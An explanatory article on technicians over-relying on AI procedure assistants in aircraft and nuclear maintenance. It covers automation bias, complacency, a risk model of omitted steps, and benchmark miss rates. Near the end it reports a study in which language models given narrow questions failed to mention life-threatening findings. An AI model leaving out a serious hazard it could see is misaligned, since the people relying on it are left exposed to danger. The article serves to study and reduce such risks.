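# Over-reliance on AI procedure assistants in safety-critical maintenance

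## What procedure assistants do and what over-reliance on them means

A procedure assistant is software that shows a technician the steps of a maintenance job. It may also track which steps are complete, warn the technician if one seems to have been skipped, answer questions about the work, or give reminders. The simplest assistants put a paper checklist on a tablet. Newer ones add a language model that answers questions in ordinary prose, or a camera and a vision model that infer what the technician has just done. These assistants are attractive in aircraft hangars, nuclear plants and other places where a skipped or misread step can kill people.

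Technicians who have such help may check less for themselves. *Over-reliance* means acting on an assistant's output, or on its silence, when the assistant is wrong and a feasible check would have shown this. A technician who never checks an assistant that happens to be right all day has a risky habit but has not over-relied on it. A technician who follows the assistant into an error that nobody on the job could have detected has not over-relied on it either. The definition includes silence because people who use a tool that warns of mistakes naturally take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong.

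### The ordinary controls on maintenance work

Take an invented job, a filter change on an aircraft engine. The card has five steps:

1. Replace the filter.
2. Fit a new seal.
3. Torque the housing: tighten it with a calibrated wrench to 25 newton metres.
4. Lock the housing with wire, so that vibration cannot unscrew it.
5. Run the pump and test for leaks.

A technician must use the torque figure in the approved manual and may not change it. In the United States, the eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, part of the online federal code, requires each airline to ensure that maintenance follows the airline's own manual. The eCFR's quality rules for US nuclear plants also require documented instructions, with criteria for judging whether the work succeeded. In Britain, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *145.A.45 Maintenance data* allows a maintenance organisation to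 change an instruction only through a set procedure. The organisation must show that the result is at least as good and inform the instruction's author.

Task cards bring the manual's instructions to the aircraft. The same British rule requires the organisation to copy the manual accurately onto its cards or refer precisely to the relevant task, and to split long or complex jobs into clear stages. According to the UK CAA's *AMC1 145.A.45(e) Maintenance data*, cards should also separate disassembly, the task itself, reassembly and testing where relevant, and name the method for catching errors.

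EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM) to Annex II* (2016), guidance from the European aviation regulator, defines a sign-off as an authorised person's statement that a task or group of tasks "has been correctly performed". The person signs only after the work is complete. The guidance allows one signature to cover several steps, provided that critical steps remain clearly identifiable, so the filter card might carry five signatures or one.

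Critical work also gets an *independent inspection*, in which a qualified person who did not do the work checks it when it is finished. The US airline and nuclear rules both bar people from inspecting their own work, and a nuclear procedure can include a hold point, beyond which nobody may proceed without the inspector's consent. Under the UK CAA's *AMC4 145.A.48(c)(2) Performance of maintenance*, the inspector checks for correct assembly, locking and sense of operation (whether a control moves things the right way), and the work card records both the inspector and the person who did the work. Whether the filter job gets such an inspection depends on how the organisation has classed it. This example assumes that it does, and that an inspector must see the housing before anyone releases the aircraft.

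All of this depends on people following the card, and often they don't. *Procedural Compliance in Aviation Maintenance* (Key, Schroeder and colleagues, 2022), a handbook from the US Federal Aviation Administration, reports estimates that failure to follow procedures contributes to between 40.5% and 87% of maintenance-related events. The range is so wide that the underlying studies presumably count different things. Only 16–34% of the failures are deliberate. Maintenance personnel also work under time pressure. In surveys, 75–80% believed they could not finish a job in time if they followed every procedure.

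One of the handbook's cases shows that over-reliance can occur without software. In January 2003 a Beechcraft 1900D crashed on take-off, killing everyone aboard, after a mechanic had incorrectly rigged the elevator control system. The mechanic was new to that maintenance check, but the inspector knew he had rigged flight controls before. The inspector therefore did not supervise him closely and let him skip steps, one of which would probably have exposed the fault. The same inspector then checked the finished work, so the formal second check relied on the same assumption that the mechanic's experience was sufficient.

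### Four functions, and the habits they replace

*Model of Procedure Usage* (Le Blanc, Oxstrand and Waicosky, 2012) gives a good account of how workers in the nuclear industry use paper procedures. It draws on interviews with ten field operators and five maintenance technicians at one US plant, and on focus groups with 34 people from several organisations. It breaks a single step into the questions a worker has to settle, such as "Am I on the right step?" and "Was the expected response achieved?", and lists what software ought to take over. The study did not measure whether people check less once software has taken over, but its list is a fair guide to the habits that over-reliance could weaken.

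An assistant that shows the procedure replaces much of a worker's reading. With paper, a worker reads the whole procedure before the job and tends to read several steps ahead during it, in case one action must quickly follow another. Le Blanc and colleagues want software to flag such dependencies, because people sometimes forget to look ahead. They also want it to confirm by barcode or text recognition that the worker is at the right component, since labels such as MFW-11A and MFW-11B are easy to confuse. But a technician who sees one step at a time may stop reading ahead, and one who scans barcodes may stop reading labels. Technicians who read less could lose their understanding of the whole job. Someone who has read the filter card to the end knows before starting that the housing needs wire, and may notice afterwards if the wire is still in the toolbox.

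Many plants track progress through paper procedures with "circle-slash", in which the worker circles a step on starting it and draws a slash through the circle on finishing, sometimes adding initials. Software can highlight the current step and mark it complete, but the worker may then stop making the deliberate judgement, once prompted by drawing the slash, that the step is finished. Dropping the pencil marks could still help workers attend to the equipment, since Le Blanc and colleagues found marking burdensome enough that it might distract them from it.

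An *omitted step* is a step of the maintenance procedure that nobody carried out. With a paper procedure, the technician catches omissions by looking back for unmarked steps and by looking at the equipment before signing. Technicians may stop doing both when software detects omissions for them. The detector's *miss rate* is the share of omissions it fails to flag, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of correctly done steps it flags. Technicians who stop looking back lose a second chance to catch the omissions that the detector misses.

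Reminders cover steps that fall due later. Nuclear procedures contain "When/Then" steps, which a worker can move past but must return to once a condition is met. The filter card might include a second leak check after ten minutes of running. Without software, the technician has to remember the check, write a note, or tell a colleague at shift change. If she relies on the software to remind her, she may do none of these, and nothing else will prompt her if the reminder fails to appear.

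### Fixed rules and learned models

Le Blanc and colleagues had in mind a *computer-based procedure*, which is a procedure on a device that tracks the current step and can hide irrelevant steps or check entries by fixed rules. For the filter job, it might reject any torque entry other than 25, or refuse to open step 5 until someone has marked step 4 as done. Such a system can be wrong. Its author may have typed the wrong limit, and the rule accepts a tap on "done" even if there is no wire on the housing. But the same input always produces the same result, and an engineer can read the rule, test it, and tell technicians what it does not cover.

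Assistants built on learned models offer less of that assurance. *AI-based worker guidance in assembly and disassembly operations* (Chavan and Krüger, 2026) describes one that works from video. Experts wear camera glasses and narrate a job. A language model turns the narration into a graph showing which steps must come before others, and an expert corrects it. During later work, a vision model recognises each action, the software adds it to a history of completed steps, and a language model identifies the next permissible step. Workers don't have to tap "done", which removes one weakness of fixed rules, but the record of progress is now inferred and can be wrong.

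Chavan and Krüger tested the system offline on recordings of people dismantling a workstation computer. It named the right next step 76% of the time after learning from one demonstration and 84% after four, which still leaves about one error in every six predictions. They consider this good enough for advice that complements human judgement, but that is reasonable only as long as people keep using their own judgement. Their published algorithm also adds each recognised step to the history and never removes it. If a system of this design mistook handling the wire for fitting it, the guidance would move on to the leak test.

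Language models fail in a different way. *DiagFlowBench* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the full text of industrial troubleshooting procedures and told them to abstain when a report matched nothing in the procedure. In some turns, the simulated operator then raised something the procedure did not cover. Depending on the model, 2.2–8.6% of replies to these turns named a non-existent step, while 15.7–67.4% named a real step that did not apply, an error termed forced mapping. The rates varied so much that a technician used to one model could not have predicted how another would behave. The ten models are not the newest, and current ones may do better.

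Forced mapping makes an assistant's output harder to verify. *Verification* means comparing the output with the approved manual or with the equipment itself. For example, a technician may report that the old seal came out torn, with a piece missing. The card has no branch for this, and the assistant replies that the next step is to fit the new seal. If the technician checks the card, it will confirm that this is step 2. The technician can discover that the advice is wrong for now only by looking inside the housing, where the missing piece may be.

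### Commission errors and missed-problem errors

A person makes a *commission error* by following an aid's wrong instruction or advice. In the filter job, the technician asks the assistant for the torque and gets 35 newton metres, the figure for a larger housing on another engine. She sets the wrench to 35 and tightens. The approved figure, 25, was on the card, and checking it would have taken a few seconds, so this is also over-reliance.

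In *Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments with simulated monitoring tasks and written scenarios, the psychologist Skitka defines commission errors to include both following an automated directive without looking at the other information and seeing that information but following the directive anyway. A larger "25" on the card might help a technician who did not look, but would do little for one who saw the number and assumed that the assistant had a more recent revision.

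A *missed-problem error* is a failure to notice a problem because the aid did not flag it. Suppose the torque is correct, but a colleague calls the technician away before she fits the wire. The assistant's camera has misread her earlier movements, so when she returns, it shows step 4 as complete and gives no warning. She runs the leak test without fitting the wire. The test passes because a correctly tightened housing does not leak at first, even without wire, but it can work loose over the following weeks. An inspector would have to look at the housing itself to find that it is unlocked, because the assistant's record shows all five steps as complete.

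Skitka, like much of the research literature, calls this second kind an "omission error". The name can cause confusion in maintenance, where "omission" already means work left undone. EASA, for example, asks for sign-off procedures aimed at "preventing omissions", meaning skipped steps. A skipped step and an omission error can each occur without the other. A technician can leave out the wire when she is using no aid at all. She can also carry out every step and still make a missed-problem error, if the assistant fails to flag a nick in the new seal and she therefore does not notice it. And if the assistant wrongly directs her straight from torque to leak test and she complies, she skips a step, but her error is one of commission.

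### Automation bias, complacency and calibrated trust

Skitka attributes both kinds of error to *automation bias*, the tendency to use an aid's output in place of one's own search for information. This tendency usually does no visible harm because the aid is usually right.

In the study of automation, it is more useful to define *complacency* as a behaviour than as a feeling. People are complacent when they check an automated aid, or the work it covers, less often than its actual reliability warrants. An observer can count checks without guessing at anyone's state of mind. Key and colleagues use the everyday meaning, a sense of calm or safety that can cause a lack of awareness, and their recommendations include consistent use of checklists. That is sound advice against carelessness, but it helps less when people have stopped questioning the checklist itself.

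It is hard to say how much checking a job warrants. If an assistant gives a wrong torque once in 200 jobs, and looking up the figure takes half a minute, then catching one error takes 100 minutes of checking. That seems worthwhile for an engine filter but might not be for a cabin trim panel. A low rate of checking is therefore not complacent in itself. One bad outcome does not prove complacency either, because a technician who looks up nine torque values in ten can still act on a wrong one the tenth time. The technician would have over-relied on the assistant on that occasion, but their general habits may be defensible.

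*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the aid is on the task at hand. Trust can be too low as well as too high, so a technician who dismisses correct warnings is also miscalibrated. The task matters a good deal when an assistant mixes fixed rules with learned models, because its reliability can vary from one task to another. The same tablet may be almost perfect at displaying the approved torque, fairly good at recognising that someone has changed a filter, and poor at detecting wire behind a bracket. A technician who has watched it display the correct torque for a year has learned very little about how well it detects wire.

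## Why a reliable assistant can reduce checking

Suppose the assistant on the filter job has recognised the locking wire correctly for six months. The technician still means to look at the housing before she signs, but on most days she now glances at the tablet instead. Researchers give three main explanations for this kind of change: other work draws attention away from the aid, trust in the aid grows, and people are bad at watching for things that almost never happen.

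The explanations for reduced checking come mostly from research on pilots, drivers and control-room operators. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* and questioned how far such research applies to office work, because it typically studies perceptual and motor tasks, often in emergencies. Maintenance differs from both settings because a technician handles the equipment herself, sets much of her own pace, and can inspect the work at any time before she closes up. The same mechanisms probably operate in a hangar, but their effects may differ in size.

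### Attention goes to the work that seems to need it

Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated as separate problems, and explained both through attention. Someone with several tasks cannot watch them all, so she looks where looking seems most useful. Manual tasks soon go wrong if she neglects them, while the automated task continues without her, and each check that finds nothing wrong makes the next seem less worthwhile. On this account, complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A technician can therefore stop checking the assistant without having decided to trust it. She may be fitting a seal with both hands while a colleague asks a question and another aircraft waits, so checking the wire that the tablet shows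 as fitted never becomes her most urgent task.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) summarises experiments in which people who monitored highly reliable automation alongside other tasks were poor at noticing its failures, whereas those with no other tasks detected almost all of them. The poor detection might have come from using novices, or from making the automation fail unrealistically often, so the experimenters repeated the work with highly experienced pilots and with infrequent faults, and found the same results.

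Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation* that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when the work becomes less demanding. If they are right, an assistant that leaves a technician with very little to think about could make her checking worse, even on a quiet night shift.

### Trust grows when nobody sees the failures

Lee and See treat reliance as a behaviour and trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. In their model, beliefs about the aid shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and people act on that intention if circumstances allow. Workload, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect the intention, so trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. For example, drivers using a navigation aid lost more trust after its errors in a familiar city,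 where they felt confident, than in an unfamiliar one. A technician who has changed 200 filters may likewise give up on a faulty assistant sooner than a beginner would.

People can base their beliefs about an aid on its past performance, on an understanding of how it works, or on knowledge of its purpose. A technician can't see how a vision model decides that a wire is in place, so she has to rely on its record and on what her employer has told her. What she is told may strongly affect her trust at the start. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, operators initially trusted automation highly after reading a description of its purpose.

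People learn about an aid mainly by watching it, and they may watch a trusted aid less. Lee and See point out that trust can then keep growing despite occasional faults. Suppose, using invented figures, that technicians omit a step in one filter job in 50 and the assistant misses one omission in ten. It will then miss an omission about once in 500 jobs, and an assistant with three times the miss rate will miss one about once in 167. The better assistant has an 82% chance of getting through 100 jobs without a miss and the worse one 55%, so a clean record over 100 jobs hardly distinguishes them. A technician who has stopped looking at the housing has even less evidence, because she won't see the misses that do occur.

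Track workers near Doncaster, England, drew a similar conclusion from even less evidence in May 2015. According to *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, the team had walked back from a work site without trouble while trains were still running. They assumed they could do the same after lunch, and had a near miss.

When people see a failure, their trust falls and recovers gradually. According to Lee and See, a small fault with unpredictable results reduces trust more than a large, constant one. They also cite experiments in which a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently. People can therefore judge each machine separately, though perhaps not each function of one tablet.

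Questionnaires about trust are a poor guide to what people do. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave 17 military aviators simulated flight tasks with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. The trust that aviators reported did not predict how much they used the automation, but they followed its prompts more when their workload was higher. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect of trust, and the study measured use of the automation, not failure to check it. An older experiment that Lee and See cite measured how many failures people detected. When reliability was constant, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of failures, against 18.7% for low scorers, although the questionnaire's name suggests that high scorers would detect fewer.

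### Rare failures are hard to watch for

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes operators of automated process plants, whose remaining job was to watch for faults and take over. It notes that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The usual remedy is an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators will not monitor it effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time.

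The half-hour limit would apply to a supervisor whose job was to watch the assistant's running log for errors, but not directly to a technician, who looks at the wire once for a few seconds. Bainbridge also notes that making operators write down readings is a classic way to keep them attentive, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A technician can presumably tap "wire confirmed" in the same way.

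The problem gets worse over the years because people find it hard to recall knowledge they rarely use. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. By the same reasoning, technicians who learned the filter job from paper may be good at checking an assistant, while those who have always had one may be slower to notice that a housing looks wrong.

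One of Bainbridge's ironies is that a plant operator cannot verify a computer's decisions in real time when the computer takes more factors into account, and works faster, than any person could. This fits maintenance less well, because the technician only has to see whether there is a wire.

### Where the explanations disagree

All three explanations predict less effective checking as reliability rises. They differ mainly on workload and experience.

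| Explanation | Higher reliability | Heavier workload | More experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Looking at the aid seems less worthwhile | Checking falls because other tasks compete | Gives little protection |
| Trust | Checking falls as people come to believe in the aid, which takes time | One influence among several | Failures that people notice lower trust; a long clean run raises it |
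| Rare failures | People have fewer failures to notice and stop expecting them | Checking suffers even when there is nothing else to do | Skill at checking fades if people no longer do the task themselves |

A technician with one job and no interruptions would be a good test of these explanations. If competition for attention causes people to check less, she should check well. Bainbridge's argument implies that she will still lapse if the assistant hardly ever fails, and Young and Stanton's argument implies that the light workload itself will impair her. The experiments in which people with a single task caught nearly all failures favour the attention explanation, although laboratory sessions are much shorter than the months a technician takes to get used to an assistant.

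An experiment by Skitka doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. Eighty students did a simulated flying task, in which they tracked a moving target with a joystick and responded to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events but failed to announce six. These students knew the aid was imperfect and the gauges were always right. On average they missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six.

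The simplest explanation is that students with the aid had come to treat an announcement as the signal to look. Excessive trust does not explain this well, because these students underrated the aid, thinking it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. If the aid had freed their attention for other work, their tracking should have improved, but it did not. The instruments were not hard to watch, since the unaided students managed it. Overall, the aided students still responded correctly to more of the 100 events than the unaided students did, 88.7 against 83.7.

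The disagreement affects the choice of remedy. Telling technicians the assistant's true miss rate should help if they trust it too much. It would do little for people who are too busy to check, and in Skitka's experiment the students would have learned that the aid was better than they thought.

### When checking less is reasonable

People have good reason to check a reliable aid less often than an unreliable one. Moray and Inagaki, whom Aerossurance quotes, objected in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent blames operators for missing signals when poor system design may be at fault. According to Lee and See, Moray later suggested that operators may follow a "eutactic" pattern of monitoring, which is optimal because it balances the effort of monitoring against the probability of failure. Such an operator will still miss some failures because she will sometimes be looking elsewhere when they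 happen.

*Inattention to Rare Events* (Mackowiak and Wiederholt, 2011) makes a similar point with an economic model of people who plan for different contingencies but can process only limited information. They are unprepared for an event when it is improbable, when the best response to it is unrelated to what they normally do, and when preparing is more worthwhile if others prepare too.

The filter job shows how an assistant can reduce the number of omissions a technician finds in the same checking time. At the invented rate of one omission in 50 jobs, if a two-minute look at the finished work catches four omissions in five, a technician without an assistant finds one about every 62 looks, or two hours of checking. An assistant that detects nine omissions in ten leaves fewer for her to find, so she finds one about every 625 looks, or 21 hours. Checking can also get in the way of other work.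 Bainbridge cites a study in which computer aid made performance worse because the operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well.

Complacency is still a useful idea despite this objection, but researchers have to measure it differently. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) defines complacency as sub-optimal monitoring and treats the general tendency towards it as distinct from trust. Researchers who use that definition have to work out the optimal rate of checking and compare people's behaviour with it, not just count the failures they missed.

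*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* modeled how people divide their attention in a flight simulation where software handled one of several tasks. The model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was. People whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently. Their monitoring improved over time, however, which counts against complacency as the explanation, because growing complacency should have made it worse.

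The filter job shows how an assistant's reliability can make no difference to the best pattern of checking. If an unlocked housing could bring down an aircraft, 21 hours of looking per omission is as clearly worthwhile as two, so the technician should look every time in both cases.

*Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis, measured how well people combined their own judgement with advice from aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The more reliable aids helped more, but people came closest to the statistical ideal with the 60% reliable aid. Falling short of that ideal does not necessarily mean relying too much on the aid, since people can also fall short by ignoring good advice.

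The technician spends the two minutes checking, often under pressure to finish, while the people on board bear most of the risk. A rate of checking that is optimal for her may be much too low for them. I think this is the weakest point in the rational defence of reduced checking in maintenance, even when the technician has judged the assistant's reliability correctly.

### The filter job in numbers

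Whether an assistant makes the job safer depends partly on how much less technicians check when they use it. A simple model, with figures invented for illustration, shows the trade-off.

Let *p* be the probability that the technician omits a step, *d* the probability that the assistant detects the omission, and *h* the probability that her own check detects it. Assume that she omits at most one step per job, that she corrects any omission she or the assistant detects, and that the two checks are independent, so an omission the assistant missed is no harder for her to spot than any other.

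Without the assistant, the chance that a job ends with an undetected omission is *p*(1 − *h*). With it, the chance is *p*(1 − *d*)(1 − *h*), because the omission has to get past both checks. If she stops checking, the last factor drops out, leaving *p*(1 − *d*). The table uses *p* = 0.02 and *h* = 0.8.

| Situation | Risk per job | Undetected omissions in 10,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant, technician checks | 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 | 40 |
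| Assistant with *d* = 0.9, technician checks | 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0004 | 4 |
| Assistant with *d* = 0.9, technician stops checking | 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 | 20 |
| Assistant with *d* = 0.7, technician stops checking | 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 | 60 |

If the technician stops checking, the better assistant is still worth having, though she loses nearly half of its benefit. The weaker assistant then leaves the aircraft worse off than if she had worked without one. The break-even point is where *p*(1 − *d*) = *p*(1 − *h*), which simplifies to *d* = *h*, so an assistant that replaces the technician's check has to be at least as good as that check.

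Many technicians would check less without stopping altogether, as Skitka's students did. If their checks catch a smaller share of omissions, *h*′, the risk is *p*(1 − *d*)(1 − *h*′), which equals the risk without the assistant when *h*′ = (*h* − *d*)/(1 − *d*). For the weaker assistant, the technician's checks could fall from catching 80% of omissions to catching 33% before the assistant did any net harm, a wider margin than the table might suggest.

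The model leaves out false alarms. A technician who receives many of them may start to dismiss true warnings too, which lowers the effective value of *d* regardless of the rate the detector achieved in testing. The model also leaves out the independent inspection. An inspector who catches half of the remaining omissions would halve every figure in the table, unless he too reduced his checking, as the inspector did in the Beechcraft case.

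### More omissions, or omissions that both checks miss

The rule *d* = *h* assumes that technicians omit steps as often with an assistant as without one. An assistant might reduce omissions by showing the right step at the right moment. If *p* fell to 0.01, even the weaker assistant with no other checking would leave 30 undetected omissions in 10,000 jobs, fewer than the 40 without an assistant.

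But *p* could also rise because the technician no longer reads ahead. If it rises to *p*′ and she also stops checking, as many omissions go undetected as without the assistant when *p*′(1 − *d*) = *p*(1 − *h*). With *d* = 0.9, this happens at *p*′ = 0.04, so a doubling of omissions cancels the benefit of an assistant that detects 90% of them. At *p*′ = 0.05, the assistant would need to detect 92% of omissions to match the result of the technician's own check, which caught 80%.

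Independence is probably the least realistic assumption. A missing wire behind a bracket is hard for both a camera and a technician to see, especially if the camera is on her glasses and shares her angle of view. The risk with both checks is therefore *p*(1 − *d*)(1 − *k*), where *k* is the probability that she catches an omission the assistant has missed.

With the better assistant, *k* = 0.8 gives the same 4 undetected omissions in 10,000 jobs. If most of what the assistant misses is hard to see and *k* is only 0.3, the number rises to 14. If *k* is zero, it is 20, as if the technician had not checked. A manager who measured only *h* would not discover this, because the technician could still be catching 80% of all omissions, every one of which the assistant had also detected. The break-even rule for a technician who stops checking stays the same, since only one check then operates, with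 or without the assistant.

The technician can also check in ways that a camera can't, such as feeling for the wire with a fingertip or noticing that it is still in the toolbox. If these checks let her catch 95% of the omissions that the better assistant missed, only one in 10,000 jobs would end with an undetected omission.

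## How often assistants miss omitted steps

The calculations above assumed that an assistant detects 70% or 90% of omissions. Detection rates in published tests fall both well above and well below that range. The rate depends on what the assistant can sense, whether it judges the work during the job or afterwards, and how many false alarms its designers will accept.

### What an assistant can sense

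The simplest evidence that a step is complete is the technician's tick, which shows only that somebody touched the screen. If she closes the housing and then ticks steps 2 to 4 together, the finished record may look the same as if she had ticked each step when she completed it.

A barcode ties the record to a physical object. Scanning the new seal's packet shows that the technician had the right part, but not that she installed it.

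Sensors measure the work itself, but each captures only part of it. A torque wrench with a radio link can send its reading to the tablet. That reading is good evidence for step 3, but the wrench might also read 25 newton metres on a housing with no seal inside. *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (2026) lists other devices that researchers have tried, including wearable motion sensors, force sensors and depth cameras. It notes that ordinary cameras have the advantage that workers don't have to wear them.

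A camera can cover the most steps, but only while the evidence is in view. The seal may be visible for a few seconds before the housing closes over it. After that, no camera can show whether it is there, and a better model cannot recover evidence that was not recorded. The wire stays on the outside, but a bracket or a hand may block the view. Wen, Zaremski and colleagues (2026), in *IMPACT*, filmed people assembling and dismantling angle grinders with four fixed cameras and a pair of camera glasses. Models had trouble matching footage from the glasses to footage from the fixed cameras, partly because hands and tools hid the evidence.

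An omitted step leaves no footage, so the usual method is to list the steps that the model recognised and treat the rest of the procedure as omitted. If the model fails to recognise a step that the technician carried out, it raises a false alarm. If the technician handles a wire without fitting it and the model mistakes this for fitting, it misses the omission.

### Omissions in recorded video

The best recent results come from kitchen tasks. EgoPER is a set of head-mounted camera recordings of people making coffee, tea, oatmeal and two snacks, sometimes leaving out steps. In *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video*, Feldman, Shimshoni and Dror (2026) trained a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, on examples that included mistakes. They tried a joint version that made all its judgements at once and a modular version that split them between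 three components.

The first score in the table is the share of omitted steps that the model flagged; the rest were missed. The second is the overlap between flagged and omitted steps, which falls when the model misses omissions or raises false alarms. Feldman and colleagues' rows cover the 25 test videos that contained mistakes. The other rows come from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection* (Ozsoy, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2026), which used a different selection of EgoPER videos, so the two sets of rows are only roughly comparable.

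| Model | Omissions flagged | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model, Feldman and colleagues | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Modular model, same study | 99.2% | 82.2% |
| Untrained model, same study | 100% | 16.3% |
| Untrained model, Ozsoy and colleagues | 72.1% | 43.5% |
| Best trained rival, same study | 75.1% | 48.4% |

The untrained model in the third row missed no omissions because it flagged most of the recipe's steps as missing. A miss rate therefore means little without a false alarm rate. The modular model shows the same trade-off to a lesser degree. It left more steps unrecognised than the joint model, so it caught more omissions but also raised more false alarms.

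Feldman and colleagues also report 97.8% for the joint model over all 58 test videos. The lower figure is probably the better guide, because the 25 videos with mistakes contain 44 of the 48 omissions, and the higher average seems to count videos with no omissions as perfect scores. Even a 5% miss rate is based on very few omissions, in five recipes that were also in the training data.

Detection rates also vary widely between tasks, which is not visible in the averages. Ozsoy and colleagues' model detected 94% of the omissions in the oatmeal videos but only 53% in the coffee videos. In one recording, it misidentified raisins as coffee and a knife as a spoon.

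These tests do not count a step as omitted if someone attempts it but gets it wrong. The joint model caught 58% of slips, which are attempts that fail to achieve the step's goal, and only 55% of the slips it reported were real. Threading the wire but leaving it slack would be a slip, which the model detects less reliably than an omission.

### Alarms while the work is going on

Feldman and colleagues waited until the video ended to decide which steps were missing, because a cook might still return to a skipped step. If an assistant waited that long to report a skipped seal step, the technician would have to undo the torque and reopen the housing. Where the procedure fixes the order of steps, an assistant could warn her as soon as she picks up the wrench.

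In *PROVIA*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested live alarms of this kind by limiting false alarms per minute of correct work and measuring the share of mistakes each system caught. With a limit of 0.1 false alarms a minute, or six an hour, their system caught 15% of mistakes in CaptainCook4D, a set of cooking videos, and 3% in HoloAssist, which covers a mixture of manual tasks. With a limit of one a minute, it caught 84% and 21%, but a rule that counted steps without using the video caught 83% of the mistakes in CaptainCook4D. On IndustReal, where people assemble a construction toy, no system beat all such rules at any limit, although the test contained only 17 mistakes.

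These scores cover every kind of mistake, so they are not miss rates for omissions. *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* (2026) points out that HoloAssist's labels do not distinguish mistakes in the procedure from badly executed actions, so omissions can't be separated from other mistakes in that dataset. The system is also small and contains no language model. Large current models might do better but answer more slowly.

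Wen and colleagues give a good reason to set aside many older scores. Earlier tests of live detection cut each recording at its first mistake and scored the system on whether it labelled the last segment as wrong. A rule that outputs two events at fixed times and labels the second a mistake gets a perfect score without using any video.

The angle-grinder recordings, which cover 112 trials by 13 people, are closer to maintenance because they involve professional tools. The best model's F1 score, which falls with both misses and false alarms, was only 21% for recognising abnormal work and 6% for recognising that somebody was correcting a problem. The best results for judging the state of the parts were much higher. One model judged 93% of final component states correctly, though its F1 score was 33% at the moments when a state changed. This suggests that an assistant may work better by inspecting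 the finished assembly than by following every movement, at least for parts that remain visible. However, the model had a fixed camera in front of the bench and had trained on similar recordings.

*IndEgo* (2025), which includes inspection and repair, is already out of date as a measure of what models can do. Its best untrained model found 48% of mistakes, and nearly two-thirds of its alarms were false. Its finding about gaze may stay relevant for longer. Telling models where the worker was looking helped when the mistake was in view. But people rarely look at something they have forgotten, and when the mistake was out of view, as when somebody forgot to pack an object, the gaze information sometimes made results slightly worse.

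All of these tests used recordings. *FLUID* (2026), a framework for judging these assistants' advice, describes live trials as prohibitively expensive and hard to scale, so there is much less evidence about what happens when the person on camera can respond to the alarm.

### Photographs of finished work

An assistant could avoid having to follow the worker's movements by asking for a photograph when the step is done. *RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 vision-language models, including several released in 2026, on computer-generated photographs of solar installation and vehicle repair.

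The models read most printed text almost perfectly but were much worse at checking small parts. Asked whether a bolt was present in a roof mounting, they were right 67% of the time on average, and the best model was right 82% of the time. They read a tape measure to within an eighth of an inch only 11% of the time on average, and the best model managed 36%. They read a digital gauge, whose display resembles that of some torque wrenches, correctly 66% of the time on average, though one model reached 95%. Where Perrault and colleagues had real photographs of similar tasks, models that did well on the test images tended to do well on the photographs too.

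Many of the errors were false alarms. Perrault and colleagues traced wrong rejections using photographs in which the bolt was always present, and most of the rejections came with a report that hardware was missing. *INSPECT* (2026) gives an example of the opposite error. It paired images with claims about the state of an assembly, and 20 of the claims were false. A purpose-built checker caught 11 of them, and Qwen3-VL, a general model, caught none. Twenty cases are too few for a reliable rate, but a model that accepts every claim in the record would be useless as a second check on steps a technician has ticked off.

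### Hazards outside the question

An assistant may also omit a hazard it can report, because the question was about something else. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 radiology scenarios that each described a lung nodule and a life-threatening finding, such as air trapped around a lung. Shin gave each scenario to four models with three different instructions.

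When told to report everything significant, the models mentioned the dangerous finding, a collapsing lung, almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the collapsing lung in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, no model ever mentioned the collapsing lung. Following instructions could explain the omissions in this last case, but a request for a detailed work-up of the nodule does not forbid mentioning other findings.

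Shin then gave 24 of the scenarios to three larger models. With the narrower instructions, GPT-5 never mentioned the finding, although few of its answers to the work-up request were usable. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in at least 83%. Newer models have replaced all three, but the differences between companies' models suggest that a maintenance organisation should test the one it intends to use. Replies to a single narrow question averaged 189 characters and almost always omitted the finding, while replies to the open request averaged 1,770 characters. A maintenance tablet that gives one-line answers may also leave out important information.

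This study did not involve maintenance work, and the effect was weaker in a parallel set of driving scenarios, but the structure carries over easily to maintenance. A technician who asks whether the wire is in place may get a correct "yes" and no mention of the oil on the housing.

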